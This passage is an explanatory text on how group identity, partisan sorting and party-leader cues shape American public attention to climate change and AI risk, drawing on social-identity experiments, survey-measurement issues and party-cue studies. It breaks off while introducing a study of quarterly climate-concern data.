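# How group identity and partisan sorting shape public attention to long-term catastrophic risks

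## Group identity, partisan sorting and public attention: the basic ideas

Public attention to a risk means how high it ranks among the things people think about and want their government to act on. It matters because governments cannot take up every problem at once, and a danger that few voters rank highly can go unaddressed for a long time. Most people say climate change and advanced artificial intelligence are serious dangers when interviewers ask about them directly, but few mention them when asked what matters most. In the United States, party predicts fairly well who will mention climate change.

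Part of the answer may be group identity, the sense of self a person gets from belonging to a group such as a party, a religion or a nation. Nobody can study every danger, so people learn from those around them which ones deserve worry. A less obvious claim is that belonging to a group changes people's judgment even when the group has no special knowledge and nothing to gain. The classic evidence for this comes from a laboratory in Bristol.

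### The minimal-group experiments

In the 1960s, a leading theory held that groups become hostile to each other because their interests conflict. *Uncivil Agreement* (Mason, 2018) recounts a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed how fast this could happen. Sherif took 22 very similar boys to a camp in Oklahoma, split them into two teams and had them compete in a tournament. Within days the teams were raiding each other's cabins. Sherif's staff then showed the boys piles of beans that different campers had supposedly collected. Every boy guessed that his teammates had collected more than his opponents had, although the number of beans was the same each time.

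Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would favor their own group even without a tournament. He planned to start with groups so meaningless that no favoritism would appear, then add conditions one by one until it did. In the experiments that Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published in 1971, teenage boys estimated the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. They said the groups were based on the boys' answers, but they had assigned them at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not award money to himself.

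The allocation task separates several motives that usually go together. Suppose a page asks a participant to split points between a member of their in-group (the people they count as "us") and a member of an out-group (the people they count as "them"). The options are 19 points for the in-group member and 25 for the out-group member, 13 each, or 7 and 1. A participant who wants the largest total, or the most for the in-group member, picks 19 and 25. One who wants equality picks 13 each. The only reason to pick 7 and 1 is to give the in-group member more than the out-group member, even though the in-group member gets 12 fewer points than under the first option.

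*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that participants favored their own group and cared more about coming out ahead of the other group than about their own group's absolute gain. Fairness also influenced their choices, though popular retellings tend to omit this. When both recipients came from the out-group, participants strayed further from the split with the largest total, even though generosity would have taken nothing from their own group. The favoritism persisted even when experimenters told participants that the groups had been assigned at random.

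Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory from results like these. People want to think well of themselves, and some of their self-image comes from the groups they feel they belong to. They judge those groups by comparison with others, so they try to put their own group ahead on whatever measure is available, which in the laboratory was money. This happens only if a person feels like a member, the other group is a relevant rival, and the measure matters to the people using it. Tajfel and Turner give the example of language, which marks people off from one another in Wales, Belgium and French Canada. By the same reasoning, a view about a distant danger should matter to group identity only once holding it marks a person as one of "us" or one of "them".

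An early objection to Tajfel's experiments was that participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always act on it. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) raised a more serious challenge in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, reporting that people divide resources unequally even without groups. If so, some of what Tajfel measured may have had little to do with group identity. The version with openly random groups still supports Tajfel's interpretation, because members of those groups had only the label in common.

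The basic effect seems reliable. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which combined studies from more than four decades. It found that favoritism grows when group identity is made more prominent or loyalty is stressed, and shrinks when experimenters stress equality. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also describe Rahal and Spuntrup's *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025), which found the effect in every country but at quite different strengths. The artificiality of the experiments is a bigger worry for the present subject. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of famous experiments in social psychology, points out that the design removes everything people normally consider when dividing things up, such as need, merit and past dealings. Tajfel's teenagers were also dividing money,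 not judging a risk. Sherif's bean count comes closer, since the boys were estimating a fact, but that is still very different from a voter forming a view about sea levels in 2080.

### Sorting, issue polarization and affective polarization

People often use "polarization" to mean three different things. In partisan sorting, party membership comes to line up with people's other identities and opinions. In issue polarization, the opinions themselves become more extreme. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, whatever their policy views.

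In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, Fiorina uses tables of 300 imaginary voters to show the difference between sorting and polarization. Suppose, in a smaller version, that 40 of 100 voters want the government to act on some distant risk, 40 oppose action and 20 are undecided.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 28 for, 12 against | 20 undecided | 12 for, 28 against | 40 for, 20 undecided, 40 against |
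| After sorting only | 40 for | 20 undecided | 40 against | 40 for, 20 undecided, 40 against |
| After issue polarization only | 28 for, 12 against | 10 for, 10 against | 12 for, 28 against | 50 for, 50 against |

In the sorting row, 24 people have swapped party labels and nobody has changed their opinion, yet the gap between the parties has grown from 40 percentage points (70 percent of Democrats in favor against 30 percent of Republicans) to 100. A newspaper would report that the country had split in two. In the issue-polarization row, no undecided voters remain, but the gap between the parties is still 40 points. Affective polarization need not show up in the table at all, because every voter could come to loathe the other side while keeping the same label and opinion.

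The sorting row would look the same if the 24 misfits had kept their party and changed their minds, with 12 Democrats coming to support action and 12 Republicans coming to oppose it. Fiorina notes that the evidence so far suggests people more often adjust their views to their party than the reverse, though one study found that on abortion more people switched parties than changed their views. The gap between the parties can also widen as older voters die and better-sorted younger ones replace them. A widening gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that party identity changed what anyone thinks about a risk. Showing that requires following the same people over time or running an experiment.

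Abortion is also a real example of the pattern in the sorting row. Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, has asked in which of six circumstances abortion should be legal. Fiorina finds that the average answer stayed near four for about 40 years. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed at first, but they began to separate after 1992, nearly twenty years after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*.

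### How party came to overlap with other identities

The same thing happened to American politics more broadly. Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort* (2009), describes how both parties had strong liberal and conservative wings in the 1970s, then lost them as voters followed politicians in Washington into the party that matched their ideology. Most of these voters did not become more extreme. Sorting has gone further since. In Gallup's interviews for 2025, 77 percent of Republicans called themselves conservative and 2 percent called themselves liberal, while 59 percent of Democrats called themselves liberal.

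*I Disrespectfully Agree* (Mason, 2015) argues that partisan sorting changes how people behave, because identities that line up reinforce each other, while identities that cut across each other, such as a conservative Democrat's, keep a person on good terms with both parties. The article used voter surveys from the American National Election Studies from 1972 to 2004. Among strong partisans with average issue positions, the predicted chance of having felt anger at the other party's presidential candidate was 32 percent for the least sorted and 55 percent for the most sorted. The gap between how warmly they rated the two parties was 0.35 for the least sorted and 0.55 for the most sorted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The extremity of people's positions on six issues grew by only about 3 percent of its range between 1982 and 2004, mostly before 1988.

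Mason's sorting score measures both how well the two identities match and how strong they are, so some of the difference in these figures may come from simply having a strong ideological identity. Sorting and anger might also each increase the other.

*Uncivil Agreement* extends the argument to race, religion, class and geography. Mason argues that these now divide along party lines so consistently that partisanship has become a "mega-identity", and that a lost election therefore feels like a defeat for one's church and neighborhood as well as one's party. If so, this would help explain why a party's stance on a technical question can feel personal.

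But it may be wrong, at least about what changed. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a preprint covering 1952 to 2020, finds that the match between party and social characteristics has barely tightened, and that it accounts for at most 2.5 percent of the growth in partisan dislike since 1980. Sorting by attitudes accounts for 53 to 63 percent. The preprint counts ideological labels and feelings about social groups as attitudes, while Mason's 2015 article treats the liberal or conservative label as an identity, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The preprint mainly weakens the claim about race and religion. Social divisions are also changing. Hedrih (2026), in *The political realignment of America*, reports on a study which found that ideological differences shrank sharply between races and grew between education levels over the last five presidential election years.

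Many Americans don't fit either party, so comparing Democrats with Republicans leaves them out. Gallup found that a record share identified with neither party in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted the public into political types and described four groups as highly ideological and overwhelmingly loyal to one party, alongside many people who fully support neither party's agenda.

### Attention, concern and policy preference

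Survey questions about a risk measure at least three things. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the risk directly. Attention, which political scientists often call salience, is how the risk ranks against everything else they are thinking about. A policy preference is support for or opposition to a particular measure, such as a carbon tax or mandatory safety tests for AI systems.

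A person can be very worried about ten things at once, but only one of them can be at the top of the list, so being concerned about a risk doesn't mean prioritizing it. People can also express preferences without having considered the issue. Someone who has never thought about AI safety tests can still tell an interviewer that the tests sound sensible.

Party can therefore affect one of these without affecting another. Among the same 40 Democrats and 40 Republicans, for example, 32 in each party might call a risk serious, while 16 of the Democrats and only 4 of the Republicans call it a top priority. The parties would not differ in concern, but the priority gap, the difference between the shares of the two parties' supporters who call the risk a priority, would be 30 points (40 percent against 10). A headline reporting only one of these results would be accurate but misleading.

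### Why distant risks may be especially open to group influence

A long-term catastrophic risk is a possible harm to very many people whose worst effects lie years or decades ahead, or at an unknown date. This excludes a pension shortfall, which is long-term but not catastrophic in this sense, and an earthquake that strikes tomorrow, however many people it harms. Climate change is both a current and a long-term problem, because it already does damage but most of the harm that worries scientists has yet to arrive.

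Group identity may have more influence on how people see such risks than on how they see a problem like a broken traffic light. Few people have direct experience of the danger at its worst, so most rely on experts and have to decide which ones to believe. People who misjudge a distant risk may find out late or never, but they quickly feel the social effects of breaking with friends over it. Many of the victims are not yet born, so they cannot complain or vote. According to an essay in Scientific American, which gives the Paris climate agreement as an example, people who fuse their identities with policies that have major long-term consequences stop choosing those policies by their expected results.

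This is a hypothesis, and some evidence does not fit it well. People experience the economy every week through wages and prices, yet Gallup figures cited by Mason show that their views of it still varied with party around the 2016 election. In the week before the vote, 16 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats thought the economy was getting better. A week later, after Donald Trump's election, the figures were 49 percent and 46 percent. Some of those people may have been making a reasonable forecast about the new president's policies, but direct experience did not stop party from affecting the answers. Distance might even have the opposite effect, because a danger that no party has taken up has no group meaning, and people may just ignore it, whichever side they are on.

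Testing the hypothesis requires comparing remote risks with immediate ones on which the parties disagree just as loudly. If distance matters in its own right, party gaps should be wider on the remote risks and should narrow as the harm becomes visible. If Americans divide just as sharply over immediate problems such as crime or prices, remoteness explains little, and researchers should study how parties come to take sides.

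## How attention to distant risks is measured, and how much they get

Surveys can make it look as if almost nobody in the United States thinks about AI, or as if most people fear it. In July 2026, Gallup asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than 0.5 percent named technology, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026). In October, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were important to their vote. Thirty-five percent included AI and 85 percent included the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents to a September poll for Politico saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

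These results are compatible, since people can be very concerned about a risk while paying little attention to it. The apparent gap between concern and attention depends on the question asked.

### The open question

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories afterwards. The question comes closer to measuring attention than most survey questions do, because people have to think of the issue themselves.

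Few Americans name distant risks when Gallup asks them for the country's most important problem. *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running record of the answers, shows that mentions of the environment, pollution or climate change never rose above 1 percent between January and September 2026. Technology reached 1 percent in August and September. In September, 31 percent of people named an economic problem, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, and 10 percent named immigration.

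One percent of 1,200 people is about 12, which is far too few to compare Democrats with Republicans or to tell whether a rise from 1 to 2 percent is real or due to chance. The open question can show that a risk gets little attention, but not much about which people are concerned with it.

The word "problem" also makes answers harder to interpret. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the question mixes up how important an issue is with how badly it is going. Gallup's results fit this. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86 percent of people named an economic problem. In December 2019, when 55 percent rated the economy excellent or good, only 11 percent did, though Americans presumably still cared about their incomes. The word "today" may further reduce mentions of dangers whose worst effects lie decades ahead.

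It can't be the whole explanation, though. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Twenty-nine percent gave an economic answer, 9 percent mentioned government ethics and reform, and 7 percent mentioned immigration. Neither climate change nor AI reached the 4 percent needed to appear in the published chart.

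Sorting answers into categories also introduces errors. In the AP Voter Poll of November 2026, about 3 in 10 voters called the state of democracy the most important issue, and about 4 in 10 the economy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). In Gallup's September interviews, elections and democracy together got 3 percent. The AP poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), so chance does not explain the gap. Gallup's figure is for adults in general rather than voters, but part of the gap probably comes from the categories. Someone who tells Gallup that the country's problem is its president is probably counted under "the government", yet might well choose democracy from a list. Similarly, Gallup may count someone who fears losing a job to AI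 under unemployment.

### Rating questions

Other surveys ask people to rate issues one at a time. Pew has long asked whether each of about 20 issues should be a "top priority" for the president and Congress. *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy* (Cole, Ehret and colleagues, 2022) reports that 38 percent of Americans called global warming a top priority in Pew's 2020 survey. In the same year, 72 percent accepted that climate change was happening and 75 percent supported regulating carbon dioxide. Pew's question therefore separates priority from belief and policy preference. But respondents can mark as many top priorities as they like, so the 38 percent figure overstates how many people put global warming ahead of other issues.

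*Priority Voting* (Hare and Lupton, 2024) describes two weaknesses of ratings. Many people rate nearly everything the same, often at the top of the scale. People also use the scale differently, so one person's "very important" may mean no more than another's "somewhat important".

Cole and colleagues correct for this by comparing a person's rating of climate policy with the same person's ratings of everything else:

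$$z = \frac{\text{rating of climate policy} - \text{mean of the person's ratings}}{\text{standard deviation of the person's ratings}}$$

The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are. Suppose two people rate 20 issues from 1 ("should not be done") to 4 ("top priority"). Ann gives sixteen issues a 4, including climate policy, and the other four a 3. Her mean is 3.8 and her standard deviation is 0.4, so her score for climate policy is 0.5. Ben gives ten issues a 3, including climate policy, and the other ten a 2. His mean is 2.5 and his standard deviation is 0.5, so his score is 1. An ordinary poll would count only Ann as making climate a top priority, although Ben ranks it higher among his concerns. The method can't score people who give every issue the same rating, because their standard deviation is zero.

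In Cole and colleagues' fall 2016 survey, Democrats averaged 0.03 on climate policy and Republicans averaged −0.97. It was therefore only a middling issue even for Democrats, and Republicans rated it well below their usual level.

The correction matters when comparing the parties, because supporters of the party out of power tend to worry more about everything. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) reports that Republicans' average concern across all issues fell to 30 percent, from 53 percent in Joe Biden's last year as president. Democrats' average was 51 percent. The parties differed by 52 points on the environment and by 21 points on the average issue, so about 31 points of the environmental gap are specific to the environment. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) also found that Democrats rated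 most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's October ratings.

Before an election, rating questions usually ask how important an issue is to a person's vote, and the results depend heavily on how the answer options are worded. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, gives 50 percent for "extremely important" but then mistakenly reports Pew's 84 percent under the same label, which makes the two polls seem to contradict each other sharply.

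An importance rating also doesn't show what people want done about an issue. Kiley and colleagues found that immigration was very important to 72 percent of Republican voters and 53 percent of Democratic voters, and that it mattered more to Democrats than four years earlier. That increase probably does not reflect growing agreement with Republicans. Likewise, the 35 percent who called AI important to their vote may include both people who want to slow it down and people who want the United States to build it before China does.

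### Rankings and pick-one lists

Hare and Lupton instead made respondents choose, asking them in two large election surveys, in 2016 and 2018, to rank the four most important issues from a list of 16 or 18. They mostly ignored the order and counted only whether an issue made the top four, reasoning that people judge less well the further they go down a ranking. Economic growth and jobs ranked high in both parties, but overall, priorities lined up with party. Priorities also helped predict how people voted, even after accounting for their positions on the issues.

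Rankings suit the study of attention because governments also have to prioritize some issues over others. But if everyone chose four of 16 issues at random, each issue would be picked by about 25 percent of people, so finding that a quarter of voters put a risk in their top four could describe a public with no particular interest in it. Because the total number of choices is fixed, a ranking also can't show whether people have become more worried about everything.

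Asking people to pick one issue from a list is the shortest kind of ranking, and the results depend on which issues the list's writer includes. In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) offered likely midterm voters the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change, but not AI.

Putting a problem on a list can also greatly increase the share of people who choose it. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott compared an open question with a list of four problems that people rarely brought up, including pollution. Only about 2 percent of people named any of the four in response to the open question, but 60 percent picked one from the list, even though the question invited them to name something else. So when a pollster first adds AI to a list, the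 share of people who choose it can't be compared with earlier answers to an open question.

### The results for climate change and AI

Few people pick distant risks when they have to choose among issues. In Rasmussen Reports' *It’s Still ‘the Economy, Stupid’* (2026), 2 percent of respondents named climate change as the issue that would decide their vote. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts. Its list of issues included climate change and AI, and neither got more than 3 percent.

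Questions that don't force a choice give much higher figures. Yale and George Mason universities have asked about global warming as a voting issue since 2014, and EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports their fall 2025 results. At about the same time, 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* could tick every issue they considered when voting.

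| What people did | Reported by | Climate or environment (%) | AI or technology (%) | Economy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named it as the most important problem | Gallup, July 2026 | 1 | under 0.5 | 28 |
| Picked it as the one issue deciding their vote | Rasmussen Reports, early 2026 | 2 | not on the list | 48 |
| Picked it from a longer list | Navigator Research, May 2026 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Called it very important to their vote | EnviroNews Nigeria, fall 2025 | 35 | – | – |
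| Called it important to their vote | EconoTimes, October 2026 | – | 35 | 85 |
| Said they considered it when voting | Verasight, September 2025 | 44 | – | 72 (inflation) |

The polls differ in date and in whom they interviewed, so small differences between rows mean nothing. But date and sample can't explain the jump from 3 percent to 35 percent, which occurs where people can choose one issue without giving up another.

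Concern is higher still. More than half of Americans call climate change a very or moderately big problem, according to a Pew survey described in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), which also reports that the subject has not been prominent in the election year. In a September Quinnipiac University poll cited by EconoTimes, 91 percent of adults considered AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The AI answers are policy preferences, which respondents can state without giving anything up.

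The AI figures are also hard to interpret because "AI" covers much besides catastrophe. Voters who call it important may be thinking of jobs, faked videos or their electricity bills. In Gallup's October survey, again according to EconoTimes, 30 percent of registered voters called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote for Congress. People can object to the present size and noise of a data center without having any view on whether AI will escape human control. Attention to AI as a long-term catastrophic risk must be lower than attention to AI overall, but these questions don't measure how much lower.

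### Adding up the parties

A national figure is an average over groups that may be paying very different amounts of attention. If $w$ is a group's share of the population and $a$ is the share of that group who name an issue, total attention $A$ is the weighted sum over Republicans, independents and Democrats:

$$A = w_R a_R + w_I a_I + w_D a_D$$

The environment gets too few mentions in Gallup's July survey to work this through, but immigration gets enough. After weighting, the sample had 289 Republicans, 531 independents and 363 Democrats, who make up 24.4, 44.9 and 30.7 percent of the 1,183 people with a recorded party identity. Immigration was the most important problem for 24 percent of the Republicans, 9 percent of the independents and 5 percent of the Democrats:

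$$A = (0.244 \times 24) + (0.449 \times 9) + (0.307 \times 5) \approx 11.4$$

Gallup published 12 percent. The small discrepancy comes from rounding, since the unrounded counts (70, 50 and 20 people) give 11.8.

Republicans were a quarter of the sample but accounted for half the mentions of immigration. The total would have been the same if 12 percent of each of the three groups had named immigration, but the political situation would have been very different.

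Under this formula, total attention can also change when nobody changes their mind about the issue. If Republicans grew to 35 percent of the public and Democrats shrank to 20 percent, with each group as interested in immigration as before, the total would rise to about 13.5 percent. One party alone can raise the national total only a little, since a risk that a third of Democrats named, and nobody else, would reach only about 10 percent.

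A gap between parties also means little without the two percentages behind it and the question that produced them. On Gallup's open question, 24 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats named immigration, a gap of 19 points. On Pew's rating question the gap was also 19 points (72 percent against 53). But Republicans were nearly five times as likely as Democrats to give the answer in the first case, and only about a third more likely in the second.

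### How issues compete

Gallup lets people name more than one problem, but the July answers add up to only 133 percent, or about one and a third problems per person. When people think of a new problem, they usually stop naming an old one.

In the United States, much of the competition for public attention comes from politics itself. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Americans who named poor leadership might otherwise have named the economy, or conceivably a more distant risk.

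In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first, the public takes little notice of the problem, though experts may already be alarmed. Then a dramatic event brings it to everyone's attention, and people are confident that it can be solved. They gradually learn what a solution would require, including what they themselves would have to give up. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or find the subject threatening, and another problem takes its place. In the last stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, although the agencies and laws created at the height of interest may continue to have effects.

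Attention to gun policy seems to have followed this pattern quickly in 2022. In June, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. By October the figure had fallen 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in between, so some voters may have lost interest because they felt the government had dealt with the matter, rather than out of boredom.

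Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many other people, and soon stopped being exciting in themselves. Inflation, by contrast, hurts nearly everyone. It has been Americans' top issue for four years and reached a new high in October 2026, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). Long-term risks fit Downs's description better, since most of the people they would hurt are not yet suffering. Some may never reach the cycle's dramatic event. Downs thought environmental problems would hold attention longer than most because pollution was visible and threatened almost everybody, but that argument applies better to smog than to carbon dioxide, which is invisible.

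In a 2006 article, Elke Weber applied a related idea from psychology, the "finite pool of worry", to climate change. According to this idea, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one danger they become less worried about others. COVID-19 was a severe test, because if that capacity is small, the pandemic should have reduced concern about the climate.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues, in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021), found little sign that concern about climate change had declined in Britain after the pandemic began. Respondents even rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. The researchers surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, so a change in who answered can't explain the result. However, prominent climate protests in the year between the surveys might have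 hidden a small decline.

In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues tested worry and attention separately during the pandemic and found evidence that attention is finite but worry is not. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose. Worry did not follow the same pattern, and people who became more worried about the virus tended, if anything, to be more worried about other threats too.

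Gallup found a similar pattern in views of the economy. Between February and July 2020, the share of Americans who rated economic conditions as poor rose from 9 to 33 percent, but the share who named an economic problem as the country's most important fell from 11 to 9 percent. People could see that the economy had worsened, but they were more focused on the pandemic.

Part of this contrast comes from how the questions are asked. An open question leaves room for only one or two answers, so the results would show issues competing even if people's capacity for worry had no limit. Either way, a new crisis can push a distant risk off the list of things people want the government to deal with, and surveys of concern may show no change.

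Some critics say that warnings that AI could cause human extinction distract the public from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then asked how concerned people were about various risks.

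Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that one kind of worry about AI reduces the other. It is weaker evidence about whether catastrophic risks distract newspapers and legislators from present harms, which is often what critics mean by distraction. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and Sisco and colleagues' results suggest that risks are more likely to compete for attention than for concern.

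## How party leaders' signals change what their supporters worry about

Most voters never read a scientific report about a distant danger, but they do hear politicians talk about it. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to guide their own views. It can be a speech, a vote in Congress or a party label in a news story. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes such shortcuts as almost instinctive on climate, because most people cannot judge the science for themselves, but often unreliable.

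### From a speech to an opinion

A leader says something, news outlets report it, and a voter comes across the report, perhaps notices who was speaking, and accepts or rejects the message. The process can fail at any step, but politicians have become more prominent in the news. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula report in *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay about their own research, that leading American news outlets mentioned politicians in about a third of stories in the late 1970s and two-thirds by 2016. In stories about climate change, the share rose from about a quarter around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, to more than half in 2014.

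John Zaller wrote the voter's part of the process as a formula in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992):

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{acceptance} \mid \text{reception})$$

Reception means coming across a message and understanding it, which people who follow politics do more often. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits a person's values and loyalties. But people need to know which side a message came from before they can reject it for that reason. Someone who half-hears on the radio that the seas are rising may not notice that the speaker was a Democrat.

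The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Democratic leaders warn that a distant risk is urgent, and Republican leaders disagree.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the warning | Chance of accepting it: Democrats | Chance of accepting it: Republicans | Chance of opinion change: Democrats | Chance of opinion change: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 50% | 12% | 10% |
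| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 90% | 60% | 10% | 54% | 9% |

The gap between the parties is 2 points among people who pay little attention to politics and 45 points among those who pay a lot. Attentive Democrats usually hear the warning. Attentive Republicans hear it just as often but recognize that it comes from the other party. Moderately attentive Republicans, who hear a fair amount of news but don't always notice its source, are the most likely in their party to change their minds.

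If Republican leaders gave the same warning, and Republican voters accepted it as readily as Democrats did, the last two columns would be identical. Attentive people in both parties would still change their minds the most, but the parties' views would not diverge. So in Zaller's model, following politics makes partisans disagree more only when their leaders disagree.

Some evidence fits the idea that party leaders shape what their supporters worry about. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Their news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution, which presumably owe more to religion than to politicians. *Elite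 influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) describes a study of European Union countries in which the public recognized the threat of climate change more strongly when political leaders were united on environmental issues.

### The same policy with different sponsors

Researchers can test whether voters follow their party, rather than join the one they already agree with, by keeping a policy the same and changing which party is said to support it. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited students with strong views on welfare, both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. One version was more generous than any real program at the time, offering a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and two years of college tuition. The other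 was harsher than any real program, offering the same family $250 a month and nothing after 18 months. Half the students read that 95 percent of Democrats in the House and 10 percent of Republicans supported the proposal, and the rest read the reverse.

On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the welfare proposal 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Liberals did not reliably prefer the generous version, nor did conservatives reliably prefer the harsh one. Yet when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they cited the proposal's details and their own philosophy of government. They rated the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as no more influential than their own experience with people on welfare.

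Cohen's results probably overstate how much party cues usually matter. His studies used between 28 and 79 students each, all of them committed partisans. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) puts the effects of several such experiments on a common scale. Reversing the parties' positions moved opinions by 25 to 43 percent of the scale in Cohen's studies. In Bullock's own experiments, with more than 6,000 American adults, it moved opinions about a health-care bill by only 9 to 11 percent, while changing the bill from an expansion of benefits to a cut moved them by 21 to 28 percent.

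Much of the difference between Bullock's and Cohen's results may come from how much information they gave participants. Bullock's news article had ten paragraphs about the content of the bill, while Cohen's reports had one or two. In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues. Cues should therefore matter most when people know little about a proposal, as many voters do when a politician first suggests a carbon tax or a licensing system for AI.

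For *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman ran a similar experiment on a national panel. Summarizing this line of work, Van Boven and Sherman write that Democrats supported a climate policy more when Democratic politicians had proposed it, and Republicans supported it more when Republican politicians had. This held for both cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and has appealed more to progressives, and a carbon tax whose revenue the government gives back, which has appealed more to conservatives.

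A related experiment used a real proposal, a carbon tax that Washington State put to its voters in 2016. The tax had prominent supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as backed by either one. Democratic participants supported the tax more than Republicans did under both descriptions, but the gap was wider when they read about Democratic supporters and Republican opponents.

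People who knew more about climate policy were more influenced by the cues, which seems to contradict Tappin and McKay's result. But people who know a lot about a policy tend to follow politics closely, and they may care more about their party. Tappin and McKay gave people information regardless of such traits, so their result is better evidence of the effect of information itself.

All of these experiments measured policy preferences, so they can't show whether cues change how worried people are.

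### Statements in Congress and worry about the climate

Worry about climate change has risen and fallen too fast for generational change to explain. According to Gallup figures in State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), 26 percent of Americans worried about it "a great deal" in 2004, 41 percent in 2007 and 28 percent in 2010.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) examined why public concern about the issue rose and fell between 2002 and 2010. Pollsters had asked different questions at irregular times, so the study combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern. It then compared changes in the index with changes in extreme weather, scientific publications, news coverage, advocacy, the economy and politicians' behavior.

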